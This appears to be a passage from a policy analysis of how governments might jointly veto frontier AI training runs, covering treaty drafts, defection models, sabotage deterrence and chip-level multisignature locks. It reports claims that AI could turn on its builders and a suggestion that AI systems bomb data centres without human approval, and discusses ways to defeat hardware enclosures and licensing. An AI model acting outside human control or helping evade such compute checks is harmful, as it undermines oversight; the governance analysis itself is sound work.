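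If 30% of members can block a run, a larger body will stop a smaller share of safe runs by mistake. Suppose each member has a 20% error rate. A body of ten, where three votes block a run, would stop 32% of safe runs. That share falls to 20% with twenty members, where six votes are needed, and to about 1% with a hundred. Bodies of all three sizes would almost never approve a dangerous run.

Larger groups do better here because the share of members who err approaches 20%, well below 30%. If each member misjudged runs 40% of the time, larger groups would do worse, ending nearly every safe run early. If members tended to make the same mistakes, larger groups would also lose much of their advantage.

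With a stop switch, a run continues if members are slow to respond, so a government can't delay a project by not replying, as it could with a start switch. The drawback is that thirty governments would need to read the test results, agree that something was wrong and act before the run ended, and the run in the earlier example lasted less than four months.

Even with these checks, the organisation would hold a lot of power. It would operate the most advanced AI systems, control most of the chips and monitor how everyone used them. The proposal limits the organisation's use of AI to making safe systems, building defences and a few other purposes. It also relies on member states being able to switch off hardware the organisation operates, which would be hard to guarantee if the organisation had better AI than they did. The proposal's author is unsure whether the overall approach would do more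 good than harm.

### National permission backed by a supply of chips

Belfield would leave the decision about each run with the country where it takes place. Companies would first notify their government of planned frontier runs and later submit a risk assessment. Eventually, they might need approval before starting, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. A regulator could also block the release of a finished model. The usual threshold would start at 10²⁶ FLOP and rise over time, so that only a few companies ever had to apply.

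An International AI Agency would agree common standards with these regulators and check that the regulators followed them, at first remotely and perhaps later by inspecting data centres. It would also promote AI research and share the benefits, a dual mandate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's for nuclear power. It would not vote on individual runs.

A Secure Chips Agreement would press countries to meet the agency's standards. Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that did not. Only a few countries need to take part, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in production. The agreement would affect fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so ordinary computing could continue as before.

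This gives the supplier countries something like a veto over a whole country rather than a single run. If one company in the United Arab Emirates planned a reckless run and its government did nothing, the suppliers could only cut off the country's future chips. That would punish every other company there, and it would not stop the run if the chips had already arrived. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new ones soon make them obsolete. This gives a country good reason not to stay outside the agreement for years, but a company could finish a run on its existing chips in a few months.

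The chip agreement could also create resentment. Some countries think the Non-Proliferation Treaty unfairly divides states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not, and they could say the same of an agreement run by chip exporters. Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside the international agency, at least at first. In response to the charge that his scheme would antagonise China, he says that existing export controls already deny it advanced chips, and that his agreement would offer a way to regain access to them.

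His plan does include a true veto. One of several features that exporters might build into future chips is a multisignature lock, which he calls "akin to distributing a veto". The lock is mainly meant to make smuggled chips useless. Who holds the keys matters much less for that purpose than for judging training runs, and he does not specify it. If the supplier countries held all the keys, they could control training in every country that bought from them, and the buyers would have no say.

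His fourth institution is a shared project, a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies, modelled loosely on the programme that built the F-35 fighter jet. He ranks it above private and purely national projects on legitimacy, safety and three other qualities, but last on feasibility. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, so his plan relies on national regulators and chip exports to manage the rivalry between the United States and China, where joint control is most needed.

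### Two signatures below a ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty led by the United States and China. It contains the clearest veto over individual training runs, although it would prohibit most of the runs that anyone wants to veto. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to make it safe. They think this could take decades.

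The draft divides training runs by size:

| Size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The treaty sets a lower cap, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of an existing model. This stops a company from indefinitely improving a model it made before the treaty. The limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its developer could not have trained it under the treaty. The company with 200,000 chips would reach the threshold for the ban in less than three hours.

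For runs in the middle range, the inspectors work at the data centre and can refuse permission or demand changes. The developer has to hand over all its training code, give supervised access to all its data and estimate the total compute. It may use only training methods from an approved list. An international technical body can separately reject an application if the developer doesn't provide enough access. A run can't start until both governments approve it in writing, so it stays blocked if either government doesn't respond.

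If two countries each hold a veto and misjudge 20% of runs, both will approve a dangerous run 4% of the time, and at least one will refuse a safe run 36% of the time. Both error rates are higher than under a four-of-five rule. But the calculation leaves out the threat of retaliation. If China refuses every American application, the United States can refuse every Chinese one, so both have a reason to judge applications fairly.

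A developer in France has no such protection. It needs American and Chinese approval, but its own government cannot block American or Chinese projects in return. Other countries might gain seats on the Executive Council that governs the agreement, but the draft names only the United States and China as approvers of individual runs. Scher and colleagues accept this because those two countries lead in AI and no agreement could work without them. They also want few parties to have a veto so that the rules can change quickly. The design therefore allows the earlier danger of two large holders favouring each other's projects, although the ban limits what such favouritism could achieve.

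### Stopping a run that both governments approved

The United States and China can each prevent a training run from starting. The technical body can inspect a half-finished model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities, but each member of the Executive Council can veto its decisions. Read literally, this rule lets either government overrule a pause that the other supports, so the United States could keep an American run going over China's objection.

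The treaty could fix this with a small change, either by requiring both signatures to continue as well as to start, or by exempting orders to pause from the Council's veto. The first option gives each government more chances to obstruct its rival. The second makes the technical body more powerful, although the Council appoints and can recall the body's director.

The thresholds have the same problem. In an emergency, the director can lower them immediately, but the change lasts only thirty days unless the Council approves it. Since the Council acts by consensus, either government can restore the looser limit by doing nothing. The default therefore favours caution when a developer asks to start a run, but not when someone discovers a new danger that calls for tighter rules.

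That could matter soon, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute a model needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now. Developers could then train models without permission that are as capable as those the treaty had banned. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, though its authors say such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

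Small clusters also create a gap. The draft would let people keep the equivalent of sixteen H100 chips outside monitored sites. At half speed, these could pass 10²² FLOP in about two weeks and reach a quarter of the banned amount in a year. The limit on clusters therefore protects the ban well, but anyone willing to break the law could evade the two-signature rule with about half a million dollars' worth of chips. Tighter limits would catch more evasion but would also put more universities and small companies under inspection.

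The strongest objection to a veto in any of these designs comes from the reasons Scher and colleagues give for a ban. They would rather restrict dangerous abilities than amounts of compute, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They also think regulators know no better than companies how to align a very advanced system. If they are right, giving more governments a vote on a frontier run would not supply the missing evidence, and even five governments that decided carefully could all be guessing.

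This is persuasive for the first run at a much larger scale, where past models provide the least guidance. It is less persuasive for a modest increase, since holders would have test results from similar models and could examine the new one partway through training. A regime could combine both approaches by letting governments approve runs slightly beyond existing models and banning large jumps. The draft has a similar structure, but puts the boundary below the frontier instead of just above it.

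### Plan A and the missing decision procedures

AI 2040: Plan A, a July 2026 scenario offered as a recommendation, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Countries declare their data centres, and the agreement accounts for 98.5% of AI chips. AI research is open to the public. Compute continues to grow, but the agreement is meant to slow improvements in algorithms.

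Accounting for 98.5% of chips becomes less reassuring as the industry expands, because the number of missing chips grows with the total. Once the world had about 13 million chips, the missing 1.5% would come to 200,000, as many as the company in the earlier example used. That figure is an upper limit on the danger from hidden chips, because a secret project would need to gather a large share of them in one country and keep them running undetected.

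Critics objected that Plan A lacks decision procedures. A plan can describe only what two governments eventually agree to do, but a treaty must also explain how they settle disagreements. If American officials thought a new algorithm was safe and Chinese officials did not, China would prevail under a rule requiring both governments to consent to its use, and the United States would prevail under a rule requiring both to consent to a ban. A government would want to know which rule applied before it declared its chips.

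Open research would at least let both governments, and everyone else, judge from the same information. One critic thought it would be disastrous, because researchers were likely to discover a way to make superhuman AI on modest hardware and publishing their work would help somebody build it. He wanted governments to restrict the exchange of new ideas and to place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories.

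Another reader objected to this alternative because if both governments watched every laboratory, both would learn about an extremely efficient algorithm as soon as anyone found it. Each could then secretly run a superintelligent system on a small number of chips, and neither would know whether the other had. The critic admitted that this would still be very bad, but preferred it to giving everyone the algorithm, and valued any delay. One of Plan A's authors replied that restricting what researchers may say would probably make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety claims, but he was open to stricter measures if governments had the will and could reduce that harm.

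The dispute bears on any joint review. Veto holders need detailed information to judge a run, and the better the information, the more they learn about how to carry out the same run themselves. Making that information public removes the reviewers' advantage over other countries, but it also gives the knowledge to people who never agreed to the rules.

Another participant in the discussion preferred to restrict the supply of compute heavily while allowing algorithms to improve, and guessed that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Officials would mostly count chips, so they would make fewer judgements about individual projects than under a veto. But the restriction would slow safe projects as much as dangerous ones, and somebody would still have to decide how many chips each country could have.

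### The six designs side by side

A true veto here means a power, held by more than one government, to refuse a particular run. The table lists the five choices made in each design and the kind of control that results.

| Design | What needs permission | Who may refuse | How many must agree | If there is no decision | Can permission end during a run? | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
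| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | All advanced development, which only one facility may do | The consortium | No voting rule | Work waits for proof of safety | Yes, staff can abort training | Monopoly, with a cap for everyone else |
| Intelsat for AGI, by Forethought | Outside runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and deployment of the project's models | The United States on everything, any four founders on major decisions | A majority of votes for runs, two-thirds of votes and six founders for major decisions | A run waits, but the United States can decide alone | Yes, with kill switches | Monopoly, with a joint veto over deployment and perhaps over runs |
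| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | Research above a falling threshold, at shared sites only | About 30% of members | Enough that fewer than about 30% object | Work continues | Yes, by collective shutdown | Monopoly, with a stop switch and a threat of force |
| International agency and chip agreement, by Belfield | Runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer's own regulator, while chip suppliers can refuse a country | One regulator | The run waits | Yes, regulators can halt runs that break the rules | National licences and a threat to withhold chips, with a true veto as an optional chip feature |
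| Draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues | Runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The United States and China | Both | The run waits | Yes, but either government may be able to overrule a pause | True veto below a cap |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Limits apply to declared data centres and new algorithms | The American and Chinese governments set the limits together | Critics found no procedure | The same criticism applies | The same criticism applies | Joint limits on the pace of development |

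## Whether states would obey a refusal

None of these designs works if a government can ignore a refusal and end up better off. A lock on the chips makes defiance harder, but a state may bypass the lock or own chips without one. Such a state will obey only if it expects to lose more than it gains by disobeying.

Let G be what the state gains from the forbidden run, p the chance that the other parties detect it, r the chance that they respond if they do, and C what their response costs the state. If the state keeps its gain even when caught, it obeys when

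G < p × r × C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refused run is worth $100 billion to a government, its rivals have an 80% chance of noticing the run, and their sanctions would cost the government $150 billion. If rivals who notice are certain to impose sanctions, the expected cost is $120 billion and the government obeys. If there is only a 60% chance that they do, the expected cost falls to $72 billion and the government goes ahead. To deter it, the rivals would then need to threaten sanctions costing more than $208 billion. That threat might be hard to believe, since sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them.

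How soon rivals notice and respond matters too. The run in the earlier example takes 116 days, and a response that stops it halfway also takes away most of the gain. If the rivals notice only after the run has finished, the government already has the model.

Sanctions may never be large enough to deter a government that expects a run to give it lasting military dominance. Such a government might still hold back because it fears its own AI. In interview highlights published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, says that AI will be much more dangerous to its owners than nuclear weapons are. He thinks that under current conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them.

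### A model of two rivals

Aarne and Petrie include this fear in a simple model of whether an agreement would last. Two major states or blocs have agreed to limits on AI, and each can keep to them or secretly break them, for example with a forbidden training run. Once the other side discovers a violation, it abandons the limits too, and the resulting race is the only punishment in the model.

Each state values the agreement at 1, winning the race at U(W), and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI. P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. It is close to 50% if the other side notices quickly, and higher if the defector can build up a lead first. The defector's expected payoff is

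U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D)

Defecting is worthwhile only when P(W|D) is above 1 / (U(W) × (1 − P(doom))). Below that threshold, the agreement is stable and the game is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating as long as the other does.

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 10%, so a state needs at least a 74% chance of winning before defection is worthwhile. They think verification could probably catch a defector before its odds got that high. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They expect the risk to be higher in an uncoordinated race, and they also count lesser catastrophes.

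The table shows how good a defector's chance of winning must be for defection to pay.

| Value of winning, if the agreement is worth 1 | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 33% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | over 99% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| 5 | 21% | 22% | 30% |

The conclusion depends heavily on how much governments value winning, written U(W). Aarne and Petrie note that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount. At 5, the state would break the agreement even if going first gave it no advantage. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between such a state and one that is content with what it has, but nobody has measured U(W) for any real government.

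If P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W), defection is never worthwhile, however good the odds of winning. That threshold is 33% when U(W) is 1.5 and 80% when U(W) is 5. Aarne and Petrie's appendix gives the threshold as 1/U(W), which doesn't follow from their inequality and would make an agreement with a very ambitious state look much safer than it is.

The model also assumes that the agreement is equally good for both sides, but a veto could change that. Suppose repeated refusals reduce the agreement's value to one state from 1 to 0.7. In the main example, that state would need only a 52% chance of winning to defect, instead of 74%. So a veto holder that blocks a rival's safe runs to gain an advantage also gives the rival a stronger reason to cheat.

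The same calculation applies to joining the agreement. A leading country with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.08 from the race, slightly more than the agreement offers. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 17%, or if the trailing country offered enough concessions to make up the difference.

### Why locks may be less stable than inspections

An agreement can rely on verification alone, which lets each side see what the other is computing but doesn't physically stop a violation. Alternatively, it can build the rules into the chips, as a shared start switch would. Aarne and Petrie think verification alone would probably be more stable, even though building in the rules sounds safer.

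With verification alone, either side can break the rules at any moment, but the other can respond just as fast, so the first defector's odds of winning stay close to even. With locks, a state has to bypass them before it can cheat. If it succeeds, its odds improve, because its rivals' chips stay locked until they work out how to free them. The worst case would be a software flaw that let one country unlock huge numbers of chips at once.

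Verification is risky because both sides keep many unrestricted chips that they could turn to forbidden work overnight, starting a very fast race. The prospect of such a race might help the agreement last by making defection more frightening. Aarne and Petrie would prefer locks if breaking the rules for a few hours could bring victory or disaster before anyone responded, but in April 2025 they did not find this particularly plausible.

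A multisignature veto depends on locks on chips, so its main weakness is a secret way around them. The parties could agree to unlock everyone's chips once inspectors confirmed a violation. But then a false accusation could free a government from the rules, and some governments would have a reason to make one.

Aarne and Petrie admit that their model is simplistic. Most states would rather lose to human rivals than have AI destroy everyone, so defeat should be worth more than 0. If it is worth 0.3, the chance of winning a state would need before defecting in the main example falls from 74% to 68%. Any detected violation ends the agreement in the model, but real violations range from refusing one inspection to running a secret data centre. In the model, a high enough P(doom) would also deter even a state certain to win, although such a state could use some of its lead to work on safety.

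They think an agreement could survive a small violation that hadn't given the cheater much of a lead. But finding one secret data centre would make everyone wonder how many others there were. The cheater might have to accept much more intrusive inspections for a while to win back trust.

### Sabotage as an informal veto

A rival could also respond to a violation by sabotaging the project. In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that states would do this even without an agreement. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that came close to controlling superintelligence alone could expect rivals to sabotage its project, so it would have a reason not to try.

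*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum summary of their paper, explains why a rival might go that far. Superintelligence could produce weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, so powerful states would not accept falling far behind. The summary warns against a secretive American effort modelled on the Manhattan Project, because its data centres would be easy to find and attack.

Sabotage could begin with spying and cyberattacks. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* quoted the paper's more extreme steps: physical attacks on data centres and then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought physical attacks were probably unnecessary. To keep the threat stable, they wanted states to announce in advance what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see into them.

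Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works like a veto without a treaty or a vote. Any state that can sabotage a project can block it, so the most frightened of those states decides for everyone, and states that can't sabotage it have no say.

Longterm Wiki lists MIRI and the research organisations RAND and IAPS among the critics of MAIM. Their concerns include detection, unclear red lines and escalation. A state may not know how close its rival is to superintelligence, especially if the latest progress came from better algorithms instead of more chips. It also has no obvious point at which to act. A formal veto would help provide one, because an unsigned run above the threshold would clearly be a violation, though other states would still have to detect it.

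Escalation is harder to deal with. According to *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, before China bombed American data centres it would have to believe that the United States was about to build superintelligence, that the United States would use it against China, and that the risk of nuclear war was low enough to accept. China would probably reach all three conclusions only very late, if at all.

The same piece estimates how long an attack would delay a country's progress to superintelligence. It forecasts how many chips each country will have and how fast algorithms will improve, then removes some of the chips and calculates the delay. Destroying 50 to 90% of existing compute makes little difference, because each year adds more compute than the last. Destroying the few factories that make advanced chips causes a delay nearly ten times as long, but only if it happens early, when there is little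 evidence of danger to justify it.

In the model, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by at most three years. The country under attack can recover some of the lost time by taking over its surviving chips and giving 90% of them to its leading developer. After a weak attack, such as a blockade of Taiwan, that developer could end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

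One rough estimate is that physical sabotage would delay a project by one to five years. The estimate depends on uncertain forecasts and covers only attacks on compute, so attacks on other targets might do more. If the estimate is right, sabotage can postpone a project that other states refuse to accept, but not stop it for good. Sabotage would also be harder for China than for the United States. China would have to hit more targets with forces less able to reach them, and attacking chip factories would damage its own supply of chips.

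### Data centres within a rival's reach

Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is meant to make the threat of destruction less likely to start a war. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this, which he calls mutually assured compute destruction.

One way to enforce a refusal is to make new chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. Another is to put new data centres where the rival can seize them. The United States would build in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each country could seize the other's data centres without attacking the other's homeland, and the staff would probably destroy the chips first. Kokotajlo recommends using both methods, because governments may suspect that someone could hack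 the codes.

Only data centres built after the deal would be at risk. The aim is to return both countries to roughly where they were before the deal, so that neither could use the new chips in a renewed race.

China cannot use this veto to refuse one American run without expecting to lose its own new data centres in return. Kokotajlo wants the consequences to be that severe so that nobody uses the veto in a trade dispute, but he accepts that some worrying projects would then go ahead. If a Chinese company found a way for AI to learn on the job, and only American regulators thought it dangerous, the United States would probably respond with tariffs and other ordinary pressure. It would destroy Chinese compute only if it feared the project more than the damage to its own economy. A multisignature rule would let it refuse that project and leave everything else running.

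In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of Plan A adds that nuclear deterrence has a clear warning system, because both sides know that radar can detect missiles in flight. Warnings about dangerous AI would come from something more like a panel of experts who often disagree. The critic also expects governments to worry that a rival would carry out the threat for reasons other than dangerous AI. An unstable president might order the destruction, or China might do so because its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did.

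### The dry tinder problem

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the deal, Plan A, could make a later race far more dangerous than a race with no deal. The concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. Plan A would pause software progress in about 2030, shortly before this could happen, but the number of chips would keep growing.

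The world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. Kokotajlo's team estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster in 2033, after two tenfold increases, and about 625 times faster in 2040, after four. If it would have taken a year in 2030, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and about fourteen hours in 2040.

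Unused algorithms would also accumulate. Companies would publish their discoveries and the countries in the deal would ban the dangerous ones, so a defector could start using all the banned methods at once. Meanwhile, more companies and countries would acquire enough compute to set off an intelligence explosion themselves.

The pause is less stable because a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week. A government that fears such a project has a reason to start its own first. If the deal then collapses, everyone races faster than they could have without the deal.

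How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Forethought points out that if AI is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, a faster race can't make things much worse. But if the risk is 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, Plan A could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

In Aarne and Petrie's model, dry tinder raises the defector's chance of winning, which makes defection more attractive, but it also raises the risk of catastrophe, which makes defection less attractive. If a secret head start gave a 95% chance of winning, and winning was worth 1.5, the agreement would hold only if leaders put the risk of catastrophe above about 30%. A fourteen-hour intelligence explosion is also close to the case in which they would prefer locks.

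Unless a veto over training runs also limited the number of chips, companies could keep buying chips to serve customers while governments refused their largest runs. The longer the veto holders blocked those runs, the more compute companies would have ready for such runs if the regime collapsed.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction to deal with the "dry tinder" problem, but Forethought doubts that it would work. If detection took several days, it might come too late, and a defector could copy its model weights elsewhere before losing its data centres. The defector could also secretly disable the shutdown codes and fly in troops to defend the sites.

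Forethought worries most that a country would choose not to punish a rival for breaking the deal, because it would expect retaliation. In a nuclear standoff, the same fear keeps the peace by deterring each country from attacking. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in retaliation, or it could keep its own data centres and join the race. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

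China might even weaken its own position. Under Plan A, each country keeps some chips in protected storage, in about the same proportions as before the deal. Mutual destruction would therefore reduce China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth. This loss would offset at least some of the advantage the critic expects China to gain from depending less on chips, but it is unclear which effect would be larger. In the first inequality, raising C tends to lower r, because the response hurts the country that carries it out.

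Kokotajlo would have companies publish logs of their research computing in real time, so that rival companies and foreign governments could spot a violation almost at once. Occasional audits would leave weeks in which to cheat. The proposal is convincing if the logs are accurate, but a defector would probably try to falsify them first.

Kokotajlo is less worried about secret data centres, because countries would have declared nearly all the useful compute. A comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal. Kokotajlo adds that if so little compute were enough to reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could reach it in months without a deal. That is a good reason to want some agreement, but it doesn't show that this one would hold.

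He agrees that rivals might not carry out the threat. In the scenario he described to 80,000 Hours, a new president favours AI, American companies claim they can now build superintelligence safely, and other countries aren't frightened enough to wreck their economies over it. He still thinks this would be better than the present course. The world would have had several years of slower research, and the other countries would have held back because they thought the risk was fairly low.

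But a country might also hold back from destroying compute because it could not bear the losses, or because its leaders were still arguing when the intelligence explosion ended. Kokotajlo himself says he worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous. Destroying compute would do little to prevent that, because the same people would have to recognise the danger.

Forethought leans towards starting with the opposite approach, restricting compute while algorithms slowly improve. If the deal collapsed, companies would need time to build more chips. Governments could also switch to Plan A's approach later, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres once they existed.

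Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative. He prefers his own version mainly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. With plenty of compute, developers could also use safer methods that were ten times less efficient. Forethought agrees that adding compute is probably safer than improving algorithms while the deal lasts, so the disagreement is largely about how likely the deal is to collapse.

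### Countries caught between the two

Mongolia and Canada would gain a lot of power under Plan A, because they could seize or destroy the data centres on their own territory. Kokotajlo thinks some countries would welcome this, and he suggests a host could ask for part-ownership or the right to see what the data centres were doing. He also expects difficult negotiations over who may destroy what. A host could become a target if the deal collapsed, which might make its citizens less enthusiastic about hosting them.

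A third AI power would complicate deterrence. Forethought considers what would happen if Europe caught up and had some data centres within America's reach and others within China's. Neither country could then destroy all of them alone. The United States would have to rely on China's help to stop a European project, and would have no way to stop an intelligence explosion that China and Europe started together.

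A mistaken shutdown would be dangerous. Suppose China misreads a harmless American experiment and stops sending codes. The United States may take this as the start of an attack and shut down Chinese chips in return. Stopping the codes is easier to undo than bombing a data centre, so China could admit its mistake and start sending them again. If China had seized the American data centres instead, it would probably lose its own, and both countries would be back in a race with less trust than before.

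The risk of a mistaken shutdown adds up over time. Suppose each country has a 2% chance per year of wrongly ordering a shutdown of another's chips. With two countries, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten years is 33%. With five countries that can each order a shutdown alone, it is 64%. If a shutdown required any two of the five to make the same mistake in the same year, the chance would fall to about 4%. A deal between only two countries can't require two to agree, because a cheating country would never agree to shut down its own chips.

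The countries could instead agree to check an alarm before acting on it. They would have several days to do so in 2030, when an intelligence explosion might take a year, but not by 2040, when it might take fourteen hours. Forethought suggests that as the stock of compute grows, highly reliable AI systems could bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. This would make the threat of bombing more credible, but nobody would have a chance to stop an attack based on a false alarm.

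## Hardware that could enforce a joint decision

Sanctions, sabotage and the seizure of data centres all come after a government has ignored a veto. A lock on the chips would prevent a vetoed run from starting, so nobody would have to decide whether to retaliate. Nobody has built such a lock for AI chips, although some of its parts have been in everyday use for years.

### From an application to a running chip

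The company in the first section wants to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP on 200,000 chips. If any three of five governments could approve the run, the company would write a file listing the chips, the dates, the planned compute and a fingerprint of its code. It would ask for a thirty-day licence, which at its chips' speed would cover about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1.3 × 10²¹ per chip.

Software reduces the file to a hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Each government that approves the run signs the hash with its private key, a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but can't use that key to forge one. The file and its signatures together form a multisignature licence.

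The company then loads the licence into its chips. It could do this with a memory stick, because the chips can check signatures without an internet connection. This is called offline licensing.

A small security processor beside each chip stores the five governments' public keys. It computes the hash itself and counts the valid signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes a short program that does this for changes to a chip's rules, and the same method would work for licences. The program ignores signatures from anyone not on its list and counts each signer only once. If the company submits two signatures from government A, one from B and one from a government outside the group, the count is two and the run stays locked. Once C also signs, the count is three and the run can start.

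The processor subtracts each operation the chip performs from the allowance of 1.3 × 10²¹, and stops the run when the allowance reaches zero or the thirty days are over. Each licence needs a number that the chips accept only once, or the company could load the same licence again. The processor also needs a clock that the owner can't change. Petrie and Aarne note that if it measured time by the chip's activity, the company could leave chips idle and save their licensed time for later.

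When a licence expires, a chip could slow down instead of switching off completely. Ansari describes a proposal in which chips fall to 1% of their normal performance, and compares it to a product Intel uses to sell extra processor features. At that speed, a company with 200,000 such chips would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

If C refuses at the first renewal, D can sign in its place and the run continues. Three governments have to refuse at the same renewal to stop it. If one government loses its key, the company can still get three signatures from the other four. If all five had to sign, a lost key would block every run until the chips accepted a replacement, and they could never accept one if that change also needed all five signatures.

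Three governments might also sign a licence without telling the other two. A signature proves that a government approved a run, but it is much harder for a government to prove that it did not approve one. Petrie and Aarne say this would probably take evidence from every device that contains its private key.

### The internet's divided key

The internet already depends on a key that no single person can use. The domain name system translates web addresses into the numerical addresses of computers, and a chain of digital signatures can show that nobody has altered the answer. The chain starts from one root key. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, has kept this key since 2010 in secure devices at two sites, in California and Virginia.

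About four times a year, people hold a ceremony at one of the sites to sign the following months' working keys with the root key. Seven trusted volunteers from the internet community serve each site. Each controls access to a smartcard, and the device needs three cards to work, so at least three volunteers must take part. ICANN publishes the script and broadcasts the ceremony.

The arrangement has continued despite disruptions. In February 2020, a safe that wouldn't open delayed a ceremony by several days. Two months later, the pandemic kept volunteers from travelling, so some sent in the keys to their deposit boxes and watched online. The staff also signed enough working keys to last nine months instead of three.

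This is good evidence that a three-of-seven rule can work for many years if the organisers leave time for things to go wrong. We can learn little from it about whether governments would sign, because the volunteers follow a script, nobody asks them to judge whether a signature is wise, and none of them gains anything by refusing. They also share access to one key that belongs to one organisation, whereas five governments would each hold a separate key at home. In the pandemic, volunteers could hand their keys to the staff they were there to check, which China could hardly do with the United States.

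The computers that check the root key's signatures also belong to people who want the protection. By contrast, a company that has failed to get a licence wants to defeat the check, and it has the chips in its own building.

### A processor in a sealed box

The flexHEG design is the most detailed attempt to deal with that problem. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three reports on it: an overview by Petrie and colleagues, a technical report by Petrie and Aarne, and a report by Aarne and Petrie on international uses.

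The design has two main parts, a guarantee processor and an enclosure. The guarantee processor would ideally sit on the path data takes into and out of the AI chip, where it could inspect, encrypt or block everything that passes. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place is the network card that connects a chip to the rest of the data centre. Other manufacturers can replace this card without redesigning the chip, and Amazon already uses its own cards to keep its cloud customers' work separate.

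A developer could still lie about what the chip was calculating, so the guarantee processor would repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the answers. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to keep up with one of the 192 units that do the chip's arithmetic. The guarantee processor would also encrypt data so that only the chips named in the licence could read it, which would stop the developer from secretly adding more chips to the run. They estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take about 3% of the H100's computing power.

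Without an enclosure, the owner could disconnect the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a mesh of fine wires, and if they detect a break, it erases the secret keys and permanently disables the chip, for example with a surge of voltage. A shared start switch needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, because a government willing to break the agreement openly won't be deterred by leaving evidence. However, a false alarm would then destroy an expensive chip.

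Heat makes the enclosure harder to build. Each Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the wall must let cooling air or liquid through while keeping tools out. One large box around many chips is quicker to design than many small ones, but it needs repairs more often, and a thief who opens it can reach every chip inside.

Companies already sell sealed modules that protect cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four such products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the top rating under the American security standard, and knew of no public report that anyone had broken them. They still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they can't say what it would cost per chip.

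The cost of tampering with chips matters more than whether an enclosure is perfect. Ansari points out that a state with a specialised laboratory can open and alter single chips, but that altering thousands is economically implausible. Ansari would therefore settle for protection that makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies, and that leaves evidence when a state cheats. The more serious danger from states is a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

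### Adding up one run across many chips

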